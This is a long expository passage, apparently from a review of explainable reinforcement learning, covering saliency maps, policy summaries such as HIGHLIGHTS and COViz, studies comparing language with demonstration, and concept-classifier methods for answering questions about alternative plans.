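The bright area of a saliency map usually covers something that belongs in the game, and viewers have to work out why it matters. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers interpret these maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated the bright area as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One paper claimed that an agent had noticed a diver on the screen but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how to refute a claim about misunderstanding, though one could at least swap the diver for an enemy and see whether the agent's output changed.

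Atrey and colleagues recommend splitting such a claim into three parts: what is salient, what the agent has learned to recognise, and what it does as a result. Researchers can then test the claim by changing the game itself. Blurring produces a picture that the game would never show, whereas sliding the whole wall of bricks sideways produces a valid game screen and preserves any gap in the wall. They did this with ToyBox, a set of Atari games rebuilt so that researchers can control every object, and tested three claims on agents they had trained themselves.

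In Breakout, strong agents tend to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around above the wall, knocking out one brick after another. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. Researchers tested this by shifting the wall sideways. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it faded when the tunnel moved left and brightened when the tunnel moved right. Shifting the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

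Their second test used Amidar, in which the player traces a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The number of points the agent earned changed by different amounts, often because it died early, but the brightness over the score varied over time in almost the same way in each case. The map correctly marked the score as important, since tampering with it changed how well the agent did, but did not show how the agent used it.

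The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its salience. One of the five enemies became somewhat more salient as it came closer (a correlation of −0.28), while another became slightly less salient (0.12). When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04.

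These results undermine the explanations people drew from the maps more than the maps themselves. An agent that has dug nearly all its tunnels on one side may have learned something about that part of the wall, so a map that changes when the tunnel moves may be accurate. The mistake is to describe what the agent learned as "tunnels", which is the viewer's concept. The agent may also never have encountered the shifted wall in training. Its output there could then be close to arbitrary, which would be another reason not to credit it with a general idea of tunnels. Three claims about two games are enough to show that a reading can seem obvious and be wrong, but too few to show how often this happens.

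Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. Greydanus and colleagues used the maps in roughly this way when their agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The maps suggested that the agents were not tracking the ghosts, so the researchers examined the game's rewards and noticed that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty.

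Maps have also done little to help people predict what an agent will do. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) used maps that mark whole objects, such as a ghost or a pellet, by how much hiding each one changes the action values. Participants could match these maps to scenes from a Pac-Man game. But in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) reviewed that study and a 124-person comparison of saliency maps with charts of expected reward, and found no clear advantage for the maps in predicting the agent's next move.

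### Which moments to show

A saliency map deals with one action at a time. To judge how an agent will behave in general, people need to see it in many situations, but a full recording of a self-driving car may include an hour in a traffic jam. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people a short selection of clips instead, which they compare to the videos that sports scouting agencies prepare to show a player's skills. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, selects the moments at which the choice of action matters most. It defines the importance of a state as the gap between the values of the best and worst actions there:

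I(s) = max Q^π(s, a) − min Q^π(s, a), taken over all actions a.

If three actions have values of 10, 9 and 9, the importance is 1, because the worst action is only 1 below the best. If the values are 10, 2 and −5, the importance is 15. A turn in a city is like the first case if the next turn leads to the same place almost as quickly. *I Don't Think So* (2021) also uses the example of a motorway exit, which is like the second case because missing it means a long detour.

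Amir and Amir ran the algorithm on 50 simulated games and had it keep five clips. Each clip covers 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important one, to give that state context. When the algorithm finds a state more important than the least important one in its collection, it replaces that state's clip with a new one. It leaves 50 states between selections so that clips do not overlap. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the collection, so that the summary does not fill up with similar clips, such as five narrow escapes from the same ghost.

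A single disastrous option can distort the measure. Values of 10, 10 and −50 give an importance of 60, even though the agent has two equally good actions and may never choose the third. The gap between the best and second-best actions would be zero. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that the values are the agent's own estimates, which is harder to fix. An agent that has not learned to avoid ghosts may value fleeing and staying put almost equally, so its summary may omit the encounters that would expose this weakness. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes other ways to choose states, such as picking those that the agent rarely visits or in which it is indecisive. Indecisive states might reveal limits that selecting for a large gap in values would miss.

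Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with three agents that played a version of Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored on average 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they picked the better agent. With HIGHLIGHTS summaries, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

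The opening clips misled participants most when they compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often called the best agent risky, apparently because it took more chances early in the game. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips, with odds about three times as high. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the basic version on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Many participants who saw its clips mentioned that the weaker agent got caught by a ghost.

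Participants in the second experiment chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who watch a short summary may think it is enough because they do not know what it leaves out. This problem affects any explanation that uses selected clips. The commander could watch five of the robot's best decisions and not learn that it gets lost on stairs.

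Another way to find the decisive moments is to replace the action at one step with a random one and measure how the outcome changes. Suppose the rescue robot reaches the casualty in 90 of 100 simulated runs. If it takes a random action at step 3 and then continues as usual, it still succeeds in 88. If it takes a random action at step 12, where it has to choose between the corridor and the detour, it succeeds in only 40. Step 12 is therefore critical, whatever values the robot had assigned to its options. But testing one step at a time can miss important choices. If the robot has two chances to leave the corridor and either is enough, acting randomly at one of them will make no difference, so neither will look critical.

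The decisive experience may also have come during training, before the rescue. To find out, engineers could sort the robot's training runs into groups, retrain the robot without one group at a time, and see whether it still turns away from the rubble. If it stops turning away only when the runs in which it got stuck are missing, they could show the commander those runs. In the terms of Malle and his co-authors, this is closer to a causal history than to a reason, because it explains how the robot came to avoid rubble but not what it stood to gain from the detour. It also takes a lot of computation, since the robot must be retrained for each group.

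### Combining moments and regions

Clips show what an agent does in different situations, and saliency maps are supposed to show what it responds to, so the two might work better together. Huber and colleagues tested this with Pac-Man agents. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or clips of situations likely to come up in play, with or without saliency maps. They had to choose the better of two agents and work out an agent's strategy.

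The choice of moments had a strong effect. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better on both tasks and were more satisfied than those who saw likely situations. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that the maps helped people recognise what information an agent used.

This may have more to do with the kind of map than with saliency in general. Huber and colleagues used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the value of the chosen action among the parts of the network that contributed to it, working back layer by layer to the pixels. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6, and its four inputs contributed 3, 2, 1 and −4. A common rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the 6 in proportion, as 3, 2, 1 and 0. In most of the image-processing layers, Huber and colleagues' version gives all 6 to the largest contributor.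 In Pac-Man, the common rule highlighted a large area of the maze, while theirs concentrated on the area around the player.

To check that the maps reflected what the agent had learned, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The maps changed, but they depended too little on the final layers, so the researchers acknowledge that the maps do not discriminate properly between possible outputs. A map explaining why Pac-Man went left could therefore look much like one explaining why he went right, so it does a poor job of explaining why he chose left over right. The study is good evidence that choosing the right moments helps people, but a fair test of whether saliency adds anything would need maps that change with the action. Because of the study's result, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining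 Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the maps with a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards.

### Paths not taken

Neither a highlighted region nor a clip of what happened shows the foil. The commander wanted to know why the robot did not take the corridor, and even a well-chosen video of the detour does not show the corridor. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a method that shows the course taken and the alternative side by side.

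In one application of COViz, the agent drives a green car on a simulated motorway. At every step, COViz saves the situation and forces the agent to take its second-best action. It then lets the agent carry on under its usual policy, records where the car goes over seven steps, and returns to the saved situation. In the finished clip, a red rectangle shows the alternative, starting on top of the green car and moving away from it.

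To decide which clips to show, COViz compares the values of the states that the two courses lead to:

Im(s_i) = |V(s^p_{i+k}) − V(s^q_{i+k})|

Here p is the chosen course, q is the alternative and k is the number of steps, which was seven in the studies. If the chosen course ends in a state worth 12 and the alternative in one worth 7, the importance is 5. A smaller k may end the clip before any difference appears, and a larger k gives later events more influence on the outcome.

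Amitai and colleagues first tried selecting situations by the gap in action values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but the resulting clips were nearly useless. The agent had a strong incentive in those situations to return to its original course, and it did so after one forced action, leaving the red and green cars almost together. Fox and her co-authors describe planners that undo an inserted action, which causes the same problem. Selecting by the final states favours cases in which the two courses separate, but a single different action is still often easy to reverse. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of different actions.

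The agent's second choice may also be the wrong foil. If the robot's second-best option was a detour through the basement, COViz would show the commander that detour when she wanted to know about the corridor. The method can accept an action chosen by the user, but the studies did not test this.

In those studies, participants tried to work out the priorities of different agents. The designers had rewarded the agents differently for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. One agent, for example, earned 8 for keeping right, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. After watching four situations, people answered questions such as whether the green car prioritised high speed over lane changes. Some saw COViz clips, some saw *reward bars*, which show how much each type of reward contributes to an action's expected return, and some saw both. The first study, with 115 people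 after exclusions, gave each person one type of explanation and included a group who saw only ordinary clips. In the second, 49 people saw all three types of explanation.

| What participants saw | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% | not tested |
| COViz clips | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz clips and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

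Combining COViz with reward bars clearly beat either explanation alone in both studies, while the two single explanations did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues describe both single explanations as better than guessing, but their sample question offers two types of reward, so guessing would be right half the time. Unless the other questions or the scoring worked differently, people who saw only the counterfactual clips did no better than chance. This is plausibly because the clips show that two courses differ, but not which difference led to the agent's choice. If the green car moves right and slows down while the red car speeds ahead on the left, the agent might favor the right-hand lane or the lower speed, and the reward bars show which.

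People's preferences did not match their performance. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last, although participants had done best with the combination. One called it "too confusing". The combination always came last in the session, so tiredness may have contributed to its low ranking. In the first study, people who saw only ordinary clips had the fewest correct answers but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7. The differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. Because a video is easy to follow, people can easily think they understand why something happened when they have only seen it happen.

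COViz keeps the situation fixed and changes the action, while *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) generates a picture of a slightly different situation in which the agent would act differently. COViz would show the rescue robot entering the blocked corridor, and GANterfactual-RL would show the corridor clear. The picture of the clear corridor would better show the commander what made the robot turn, and the failed attempt would better show what the robot avoided by turning.

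Both kinds of picture show things that never happened. A game can return to an earlier state and run forward again, so a COViz clip shows something that actually could have followed. A robot in a damaged building can't rewind, so it has to simulate the corridor from its own model of the building. If that model wrongly shows rubble blocking the corridor, the clip will look as convincing as an accurate one.

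### Choosing a region for the person who will see it

Most of these methods choose what to show by measuring what changed the agent's output or how the agent valued its options. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) also takes into account what an observer would infer. Its agent crosses small grids of coloured cells and can highlight individual cells to explain its actions. It models an observer who is trying to work out its policy, and highlights cells that should lead the observer to the correct policy.

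This relies on Bayesian reasoning, in which the observer starts with some possible explanations and adjusts their probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be heading for red cells or blue ones. She would expect an agent heading for red to highlight a particular red cell 80% of the time, and an agent heading for blue to highlight it 20% of the time. If the agent highlights that cell, the probability that it is heading for red rises from 50% to 80%. If an agent heading for red instead highlighted a blue cell it happened to cross, that would push her towards the wrong answer.

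In preliminary results from a toy environment, the agent mostly highlighted the red cells, which earned it rewards, and the grey cells, which were obstacles. It left out cells of other colours because highlighting them would have led the simulated observer to infer a policy that sought them out. The results show only what works on a simulated observer, and a person may draw different conclusions.

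Choosing a region for its effect on the viewer can also make an explanation less faithful, because the most helpful region to highlight may not be the one that influenced the agent. A robot that avoids anything dark might highlight the rubble so that the commander correctly expects it to turn. She would wrongly conclude that it recognises rubble, and so would not expect it to turn away from a puddle too.

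## Whether long decisions need words: the argument and its tests

Someone shown a highlighted image or a clip has to work out what it means, and there is usually more to work out when the decision is longer. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that machines must also be able to explain their decisions in symbols that people already understand, chiefly words. They argue mainly from how people explain things to each other, but several experiments that they do not rely on test their claims.

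### The argument

Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of a traveller explaining why she took an earlier flight than her colleague expected. If the later flight would have left her forty minutes to change planes at an airport where fog often delays landings, she can say so in one sentence. To explain it by pointing, she would have to show him the timetable, recordings of several foggy mornings, and perhaps the night she spent on an airport bench. He would then have to work out what these scenes have in common. Transmitting the scenes takes *bandwidth*, and making sense of them adds *cognitive load*.

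The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Exchanging long stretches of raw experience takes too much bandwidth and attention.
2. People avoid this cost by coining words, even for largely tacit skills, as basketball players did with "pick and roll".
3. Communication between people and machines should suit the people.
4. Machines therefore need a symbolic interface, whatever they compute with inside.

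Kambhampati and colleagues call the load of exchanging raw experience "intolerably high" and suggest that this load may be why humans developed language. They offer no experiment to support either claim. Sreedharan and colleagues describe their own account of human practice as "qualitative". Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, had already called pointing explanations "primitive" because explaining a sequence of decisions would require pointing to regions of space-time tubes.

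Kambhampati and colleagues also argue by elimination. Without shared symbols, either people would have to learn to read the machine's internal representations, or both sides would have to fall back on raw data. They consider the first option a poor way for people to design their own future, and they intend their first premise to rule out raw data.

### What pointing costs the listener

The first premise is weaker on bandwidth than on the load on the listener. Videos are easy to send, and in the HIGHLIGHTS experiments a few well-chosen clips helped people judge an agent. The load on the listener is harder to reduce, and *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) came close to measuring it.

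People played an online game in pairs, with one as the learner and the other as the teacher. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a character around the screen and collect objects, each worth plus or minus one point. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. The simplest rules for an object's value used one of these features, and harder rules combined two or three. The learner saw only the objects, but the teacher also saw what each was worth. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

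At the end, learners stated the value of each of the eight possible kinds of object. Across 208 pairs, language worked better than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became harder. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, and about 3.6 times for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule simpler than the real one. For example, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may decide that triangles are good, when the value depends on all three features.

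A second experiment, with 284 pairs, suggests why language did better. Some teachers could see which objects were valuable and where they were, but not their colour, shape or fill. Demonstrations worked about as well as before, but language worked much worse. Teachers could no longer write "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and had to describe individual objects by position or by the order in which the learner had collected them. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round.

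In an earlier version of the game, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had found the same pattern with 164 pairs. These are the learners' average total scores:

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone with no teaching also averaged 59, so chat helped very little when the teacher couldn't see the features the learner saw. This fits a concession by Sreedharan and colleagues that pointing may be the only feasible kind of explanation between parties who share little beyond what they perceive. A rule can be conveyed in a few words only if both sides have words for what the rule is about.

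In the 2023 study, participants also rated the game's difficulty. With the harder of the two rules in the second experiment, people who taught by demonstration found the game easy, while their learners found it hard. Demonstrating took little effort, but it left the learner to infer the rule. When teachers used language and could see the features, teachers and learners both found the game easy. These ratings are the closest any of these experiments comes to direct evidence for the first premise.

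The demonstrations could have been better. Three quarters of them achieved the highest possible score for the round, so learners mostly watched expert play. People can give more informative demonstrations when they mean to teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), participants moved around a grid of tiles, some of them coloured, and either just did the task or showed it to someone else. Those showing it visited a greater variety of coloured tiles and returned to earlier positions far more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. Doubling back wastes steps, but it can show an observer that a tile is safe. Language might therefore have a smaller advantage over demonstrations planned for the learner. But a robot's video of its own errand shows it doing the task, not teaching it, so the comparison seems fair for ordinary recordings.

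*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) replaced the people with neural networks and found a similar trade-off, with demonstration working better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. Language also held up better when the teacher was not very competent.

The first premise therefore holds best when the listener has to extract a rule that combines several conditions. The traveller's reason combines conditions in this way, since neither fog nor a forty-minute change would have been enough alone. The premise does not hold for every question about a long decision. People could tell from clips which of two Pac-Man agents played better, a judgment that requires no such rule. Both studies that compared language with demonstration in people used rounds of only eight seconds. Longer recordings would presumably be harder to learn from,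 but neither study tested that.

### How two people come to share a word

The second premise has more experimental support. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports an experiment in which pairs of people arranged tangrams, abstract figures made of flat shapes. One partner described the figures so that the other could put them in the same order, and the pair repeated the task with the same figures. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that a speaker offers a description, and the partners repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. They also argue that partners try to minimise their *joint* effort, so a speaker may offer a rough description and leave her partner to ask about it.

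Once two people have agreed on a description, they can shorten it. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who used 54 words and six turns for a figure in the first trial. They needed 11 words and two turns by the third trial, and four words and two turns by the sixth. Many other studies have found the same decline.

Tangrams are objects, whereas "pick and roll" names a procedure. McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, studied how 49 pairs of people communicated about procedures. An "Architect" saw a picture of two four-block towers side by side and sent written instructions for building them to a "Builder", who could not see the picture. There were three different towers, and each pair built every combination of two towers four times, for twelve trials in total. The Builder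 couldn't write back, but the Architect watched each block being placed.

The first attempts were already accurate, with about one block out of place. Accuracy still improved, and the instructions became about 11 words shorter with each repetition. Architects used "block" and "horizontal" less and "shape" and "C" more, as many stopped describing blocks and started naming whole towers.

To explain why people named towers, rather than parts of towers or whole scenes, McCarthy and colleagues built a model in two parts. The first part learns new commands. It starts with a library L of basic ones, such as "place a horizontal block" and "move left". After each scene, it considers adding a command f that stands for a longer sequence, and scores the enlarged library against the scenes T₁ to T_N seen so far:

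P(L ∪ {f} | T₁, …, T_N) ∝ exp(−w · size(L ∪ {f})) × Π exp(−MDL(T_n | L ∪ {f}))

MDL, the *minimum description length*, is the length of the shortest program that builds a scene with that library, and w is a penalty for each command in the library. Suppose a tower takes eight symbols to spell out but only one with its own command, so the command saves seven symbols each time the tower appears. If w is 9.6, the command isn't worth adding after one appearance, which saves 7, but it is after two, which save 14. A command for a whole scene would save less, because two tower commands already make the scene short to describe.

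The second part of the model decides whether to use the new command with a partner who may not understand it. The Architect compares the possible programs by their utility:

U = (1 − β) · Σ ln P(Builder does what is meant) − β · (number of instructions)

Here β is how much the Architect cares about brevity. Suppose β is 0.3 and the Architect can use either eight block instructions, which the Builder is certain to follow, or two new tower words. The block instructions have a utility of −0.3 × 8, or −2.4. If the Architect thinks the Builder has a 10% chance of understanding each new word, the tower words have a utility of about −3.8, so the Architect gives the block instructions. When that chance rises to 50%, the tower words have a utility of about −1.6, and the Architect switches to "C shape".

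In simulations, Architects with β at zero never switched, while those with β above 0.5 switched early and caused more mistakes. A value of 0.3 matched people best. The model was less accurate about which sequences people name. It always discovered fragments of towers before whole towers, but people rarely named fragments.

On this account, a word is worth coining when the thing it names keeps coming up and the speaker expects to be understood. Both conditions hold in basketball, and they would hold for a robot that works with the same commander every week. A traveller explaining one flight to one colleague has no time to coin words and has to use ones he already knows.

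New words also depend on pointing. McCarthy and colleagues noticed that Architects often referred back to earlier trials at about the time they began to name whole towers. They were directing the Builder to something both had seen, so that a short phrase could stand for it. A drawing can become a symbol in the same way. In *Foundations of representation* (2007), Simon Garrod and colleagues had people play a drawing game like Pictionary. Pictures that resembled what they stood for gradually became symbols, but this required partners to interact and get feedback, not just repeat the drawings. In *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?*, Garrod compared this game with a version in which people passed drawings along without interacting, and those drawings did not become steadily simpler or more symbolic.

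So the second premise survives for people who repeatedly deal with the same things together and can see whether they have understood each other. The tangram and tower tasks don't test the claim about tacit skill, because anyone can describe a stack of blocks.

### What suits the listener

Hardly anyone would reject the third premise, but it favours words only where words suit people best. Sumers and colleagues note in the 2023 study that teachers of music, dance, cooking, sport, martial arts and medical procedures often demonstrate, even though these fields have large vocabularies. A coach can call "pick and roll" to players who have practised it, but a beginner needs to see it and try it.

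However, words for tacit skills are more useful for explaining why someone made a skilled move than for teaching someone to make it. If a reporter asks the coach why she called for a pick and roll, she can say that the other team's tallest defender was slow to turn, without describing how her players time their steps. The argument depends only on these words being useful for explaining decisions.

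Kambhampati has also argued that people and machines fail to use words where words would work. His column "Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge" (2021), in Communications of the ACM, starts from the polymath Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces without being able to say how, so early programmers could not write rules for it, and machines learned it only once they had many labelled examples. The "revenge", in Kambhampati's view, is that researchers now make machines learn from examples even when people know the rules. He mentions a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, and compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

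This is a good reason to let people tell machines what they know, particularly in fields that people designed, such as airline timetables, but a weaker reason to expect explanations in words everywhere. In one of Kambhampati's own examples, surgical ink beside harmless moles could mislead a commercial system for detecting melanoma. A doctor might have spotted that problem sooner from an image with the ink highlighted than from a sentence about the mole.

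Sreedharan and colleagues concede that someone who hears a symbolic explanation may have to recreate the "video" in her own mind, but say that people seem to prefer symbols anyway. They do not measure how much effort recreating it takes. The effort probably depends on what the listener needs to know. The traveller's colleague can understand "fog often delays landings" without picturing any particular morning. But a rescue team that has to get past the rubble in the corridor needs to know how high it is and where the gaps are, and a photograph shows them that faster than a description.

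Listeners also differ. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that an engineer debugging a system may be willing to work in the machine's own terms. Human speakers try to reduce the combined effort of speaker and listener, so they sometimes leave the listener work that a machine could easily do for her. A machine that copied human conversation too closely could therefore be harder to understand than necessary.

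### When both sides use the same word

Kambhampati and colleagues want symbols in addition to pointing, so their conclusion holds if people often need reasons, like the traveller's, that take too much effort to convey by pointing. Words don't have to be better in general, so the success of demonstration in dance or surgery doesn't count against the conclusion.

However, people must be able to understand the symbols. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect the abstractions a machine builds for its own efficiency to match human ones, and mention Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk. In *PACE* (2024), artificial agents playing the tower-building game shorten their messages by introducing their own terms for sequences of steps. A person who joined them later would have to learn those terms to understand the messages.

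Words that two partners coin together can be hard for other people to understand. In McCarthy and colleagues' experiment, different pairs' vocabularies grew less alike as the game went on, although all the pairs were building the same three towers. Schober and Clark (1989) found that people who overheard a whole conversation about tangrams identified the figures less accurately than the person addressed. Outsiders also had trouble interpreting the drawings in Garrod and colleagues' work. Fay, Garrod and Roberts (2008), in *The fitness and functionality of culturally evolved communication systems*, found that signs developed in a community whose members all interacted with one another were easier to learn and recognise than signs developed by an isolated pair. For a robot that will work with many commanders, these findings favour the ordinary vocabulary of rescue teams over a private code.

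In his 2021 column, Kambhampati wrote that machines might one day share human vocabulary through learning alone, but he thought this was far off. Language models have since learned from huge amounts of text to use ordinary words fluently. This makes a symbolic interface much easier to build, but a machine can fluently use words that have nothing to do with what produced its decision.

Even a word that reflects the decision may mean different things to the speaker and the listener. If the traveller calls the later flight "unreliable", she may mean that it often lands late, while her colleague takes her to mean that the airline often cancels it. If he looks up the cancellations and finds none, he may decide that she was overcautious. In the tower game, a misunderstanding like this would have become obvious as soon as the Builder put a block in the wrong place. A commander who hears "rubble"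 gets no such signal. The robot may apply the word to anything it can't drive over, including a rolled-up carpet that two people could lift aside, and she may send a crew with cutting equipment to clear it. She could check what the robot means by the word in advance by having it mark everything it would call rubble in a few new photographs, and correcting the marks she disagrees with.

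## Explaining in concepts the listener has, and teaching those they lack

A commander who corrects the robot's marks on a few photographs also gives it labelled examples of what she means by "rubble". With enough examples, the robot can learn a *concept classifier*, which tests whether a human concept holds in a given state. The robot may store its view of a corridor as thousands of numbers that mean nothing to her, a problem researchers call *vocabulary mismatch*. A classifier helps by turning those numbers into a yes or no that she can understand.

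*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) uses such classifiers to answer questions about foils, which here are complete alternative plans proposed by the user. The system runs the alternative in its own model of the task. If the alternative fails, the system searches for a missing precondition, a fact that the failed action needed. If it works but has a higher cost than the original plan, the system searches for what raised the cost. If it is at least as good as the original, the system can adopt it.

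### Translating states into the listener's terms

Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a figure climbs around platforms to reach a key. The system's plan is to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and walk to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user might ask why the figure doesn't walk left through the skull, or why it doesn't attack the skull, a move the researchers added to the game for this example. Walking left kills the figure, and attacking works but costs at least 500.

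If the system played both alternatives on the screen, the user might see the figure die without knowing which feature of the scene was responsible, and nothing on the screen would show why attacking carries a high penalty. The researchers want the system to answer in terms such as "the skull is on your left".

For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers chose ten concepts for each of two screens. The system worked from the contents of the game's memory. For each concept, they trained a classifier on about 600 states where the concept held and twice as many where it did not. The classifiers averaged 99.72% accuracy on new states.

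They also used two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one, a switch affects whether the player can push the box, or how much pushing costs. In the other, pushing from a pink cell costs 10 instead of 1. Here the concepts came from 13 students, who played the games and described what they thought mattered. The students proposed 25 concepts for the first version, of which the researchers used 18, and 38 for the second, of which they used 32.

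The researchers then wrote a script for each description, used the scripts to label game states, and trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate, but that figure measures agreement with the scripts. The researchers do not report whether the students would have agreed with the scripts. They left out a few descriptions that were too unclear.

### Finding a missing precondition

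To find out why an action failed, the system follows five steps:

1. List every concept that was false in the state where the action failed. These are the candidates.
2. Sample another state by taking random steps from somewhere on the plan or the foil.
3. Try the action there. If it fails, ignore this state, because the action may have failed for a different reason.
4. If it works, remove every candidate that is false in this state, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
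5. Repeat until the budget of samples runs out, then report a surviving candidate.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three concepts, and the system samples two states in which "move left" works.

| State | Holding key | On ladder | Skull not on left | "Move left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the foil failed | No | No | No | Fails |
| First sample | Yes | No | Yes | Works |
| Second sample | No | Yes | Yes | Works |

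All three concepts are candidates at first. The first sample eliminates "on ladder", because the figure moved left without being on one. The second eliminates "holding key". Only "skull not on left" remains, so the system tells the user that the move failed because it requires that no skull be on the left.

Suppose that in a third sample the skull is on the left but far away, and the figure steps left unharmed. This eliminates "skull not on left" too, so no candidates remain. The system then reports that its vocabulary is incomplete, and the user may need to supply a more precise concept, such as "no skull within one step".

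Sometimes the missing concept is a combination of concepts already in the vocabulary. If a robot can get through a door when the door is open or the robot has a key, one sample will eliminate "has key" and another will eliminate "door open". Neither sample would eliminate the combined concept "door open or has key". The system can build such combinations from existing classifiers, so nobody has to label new examples.

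Sreedharan and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many states and actions, some adequate vocabulary always exists. Their proof gives every state its own concept. Such a vocabulary would be useless to a listener, because each concept would refer to a single situation. The practical question is whether the concepts people already have are enough.

A surviving candidate could still be wrong. The system may not have sampled the state that would eliminate it, or the candidate may always occur together with the real precondition. If every passage with rubble is also dusty, "no dust" will survive whenever "no rubble" does. The samples also come only from near the plan and the foil, so the result applies only there. This is usually enough to answer the question, but the user should not treat the result as a rule for the whole game.

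### Finding a hidden cost

When the foil works but costs too much, there is no single failed action to examine. The system instead looks for concepts that guarantee a minimum cost for each step:

C({c₁, …, c_k}, a) = the lowest cost of action a in any state where c₁ to c_k all hold.

Suppose a Sokoban plan costs 15, and the user's foil includes two pushes from pink cells. In the sampled states with "wall on left", pushes cost either 1 or 10, so that concept guarantees only that a push costs at least 1. In the states with "on pink cell", every push costs 10, so the foil costs at least 20, more than the whole plan. The system can therefore explain why the foil costs more by mentioning pink cells, without describing every cost in the game.

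The search first allows one concept per step. If the guaranteed costs don't add up to more than the cost of the plan, it allows two concepts per step, then three, and so on. This covers actions whose cost is high only when several conditions hold at once.

"At least" is a strong claim to make from samples, because a single push from a pink cell with a cost below the stated minimum would disprove it. The system may not have sampled such a push.

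### How confident the system should be

Because the candidates come from the user, a careless search could easily confirm what she already believes. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that each explanation is true, and the system gives only explanations whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

Let P be the current probability that a concept is a precondition of an action, and let q be the share of all sampled states in which the concept holds. Each time the action works in a state where the concept holds, the probability rises to

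P′ = P / (P + q(1 − P)).

The formula assumes that a concept which isn't a precondition is as common in states where the action works as in states generally. Suppose P starts at 50%. If the concept holds in only 20% of states, finding it in one state where the action works raises P to 83%, because it would be unlikely to appear there by coincidence. If it holds in 95% of states, one such observation raises P to just 51%, and ten raise it to 63%.

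The same idea applies to costs. If most pushes have a low cost, a high cost for pushes from pink cells is good evidence that pink cells matter, but it is weak evidence if most pushes have a high cost.

Classifier errors complicate the search. At 99.72% accuracy, a classifier makes about 1.4 mistakes in 500 samples, and under the simple rule one mistake is enough to eliminate the true precondition. In the experiments, this happened with some of the less accurate classifiers, and the search ended with no candidates, as if a concept were missing. An empty list can therefore mean either that the user's vocabulary is too small or that a classifier is faulty.

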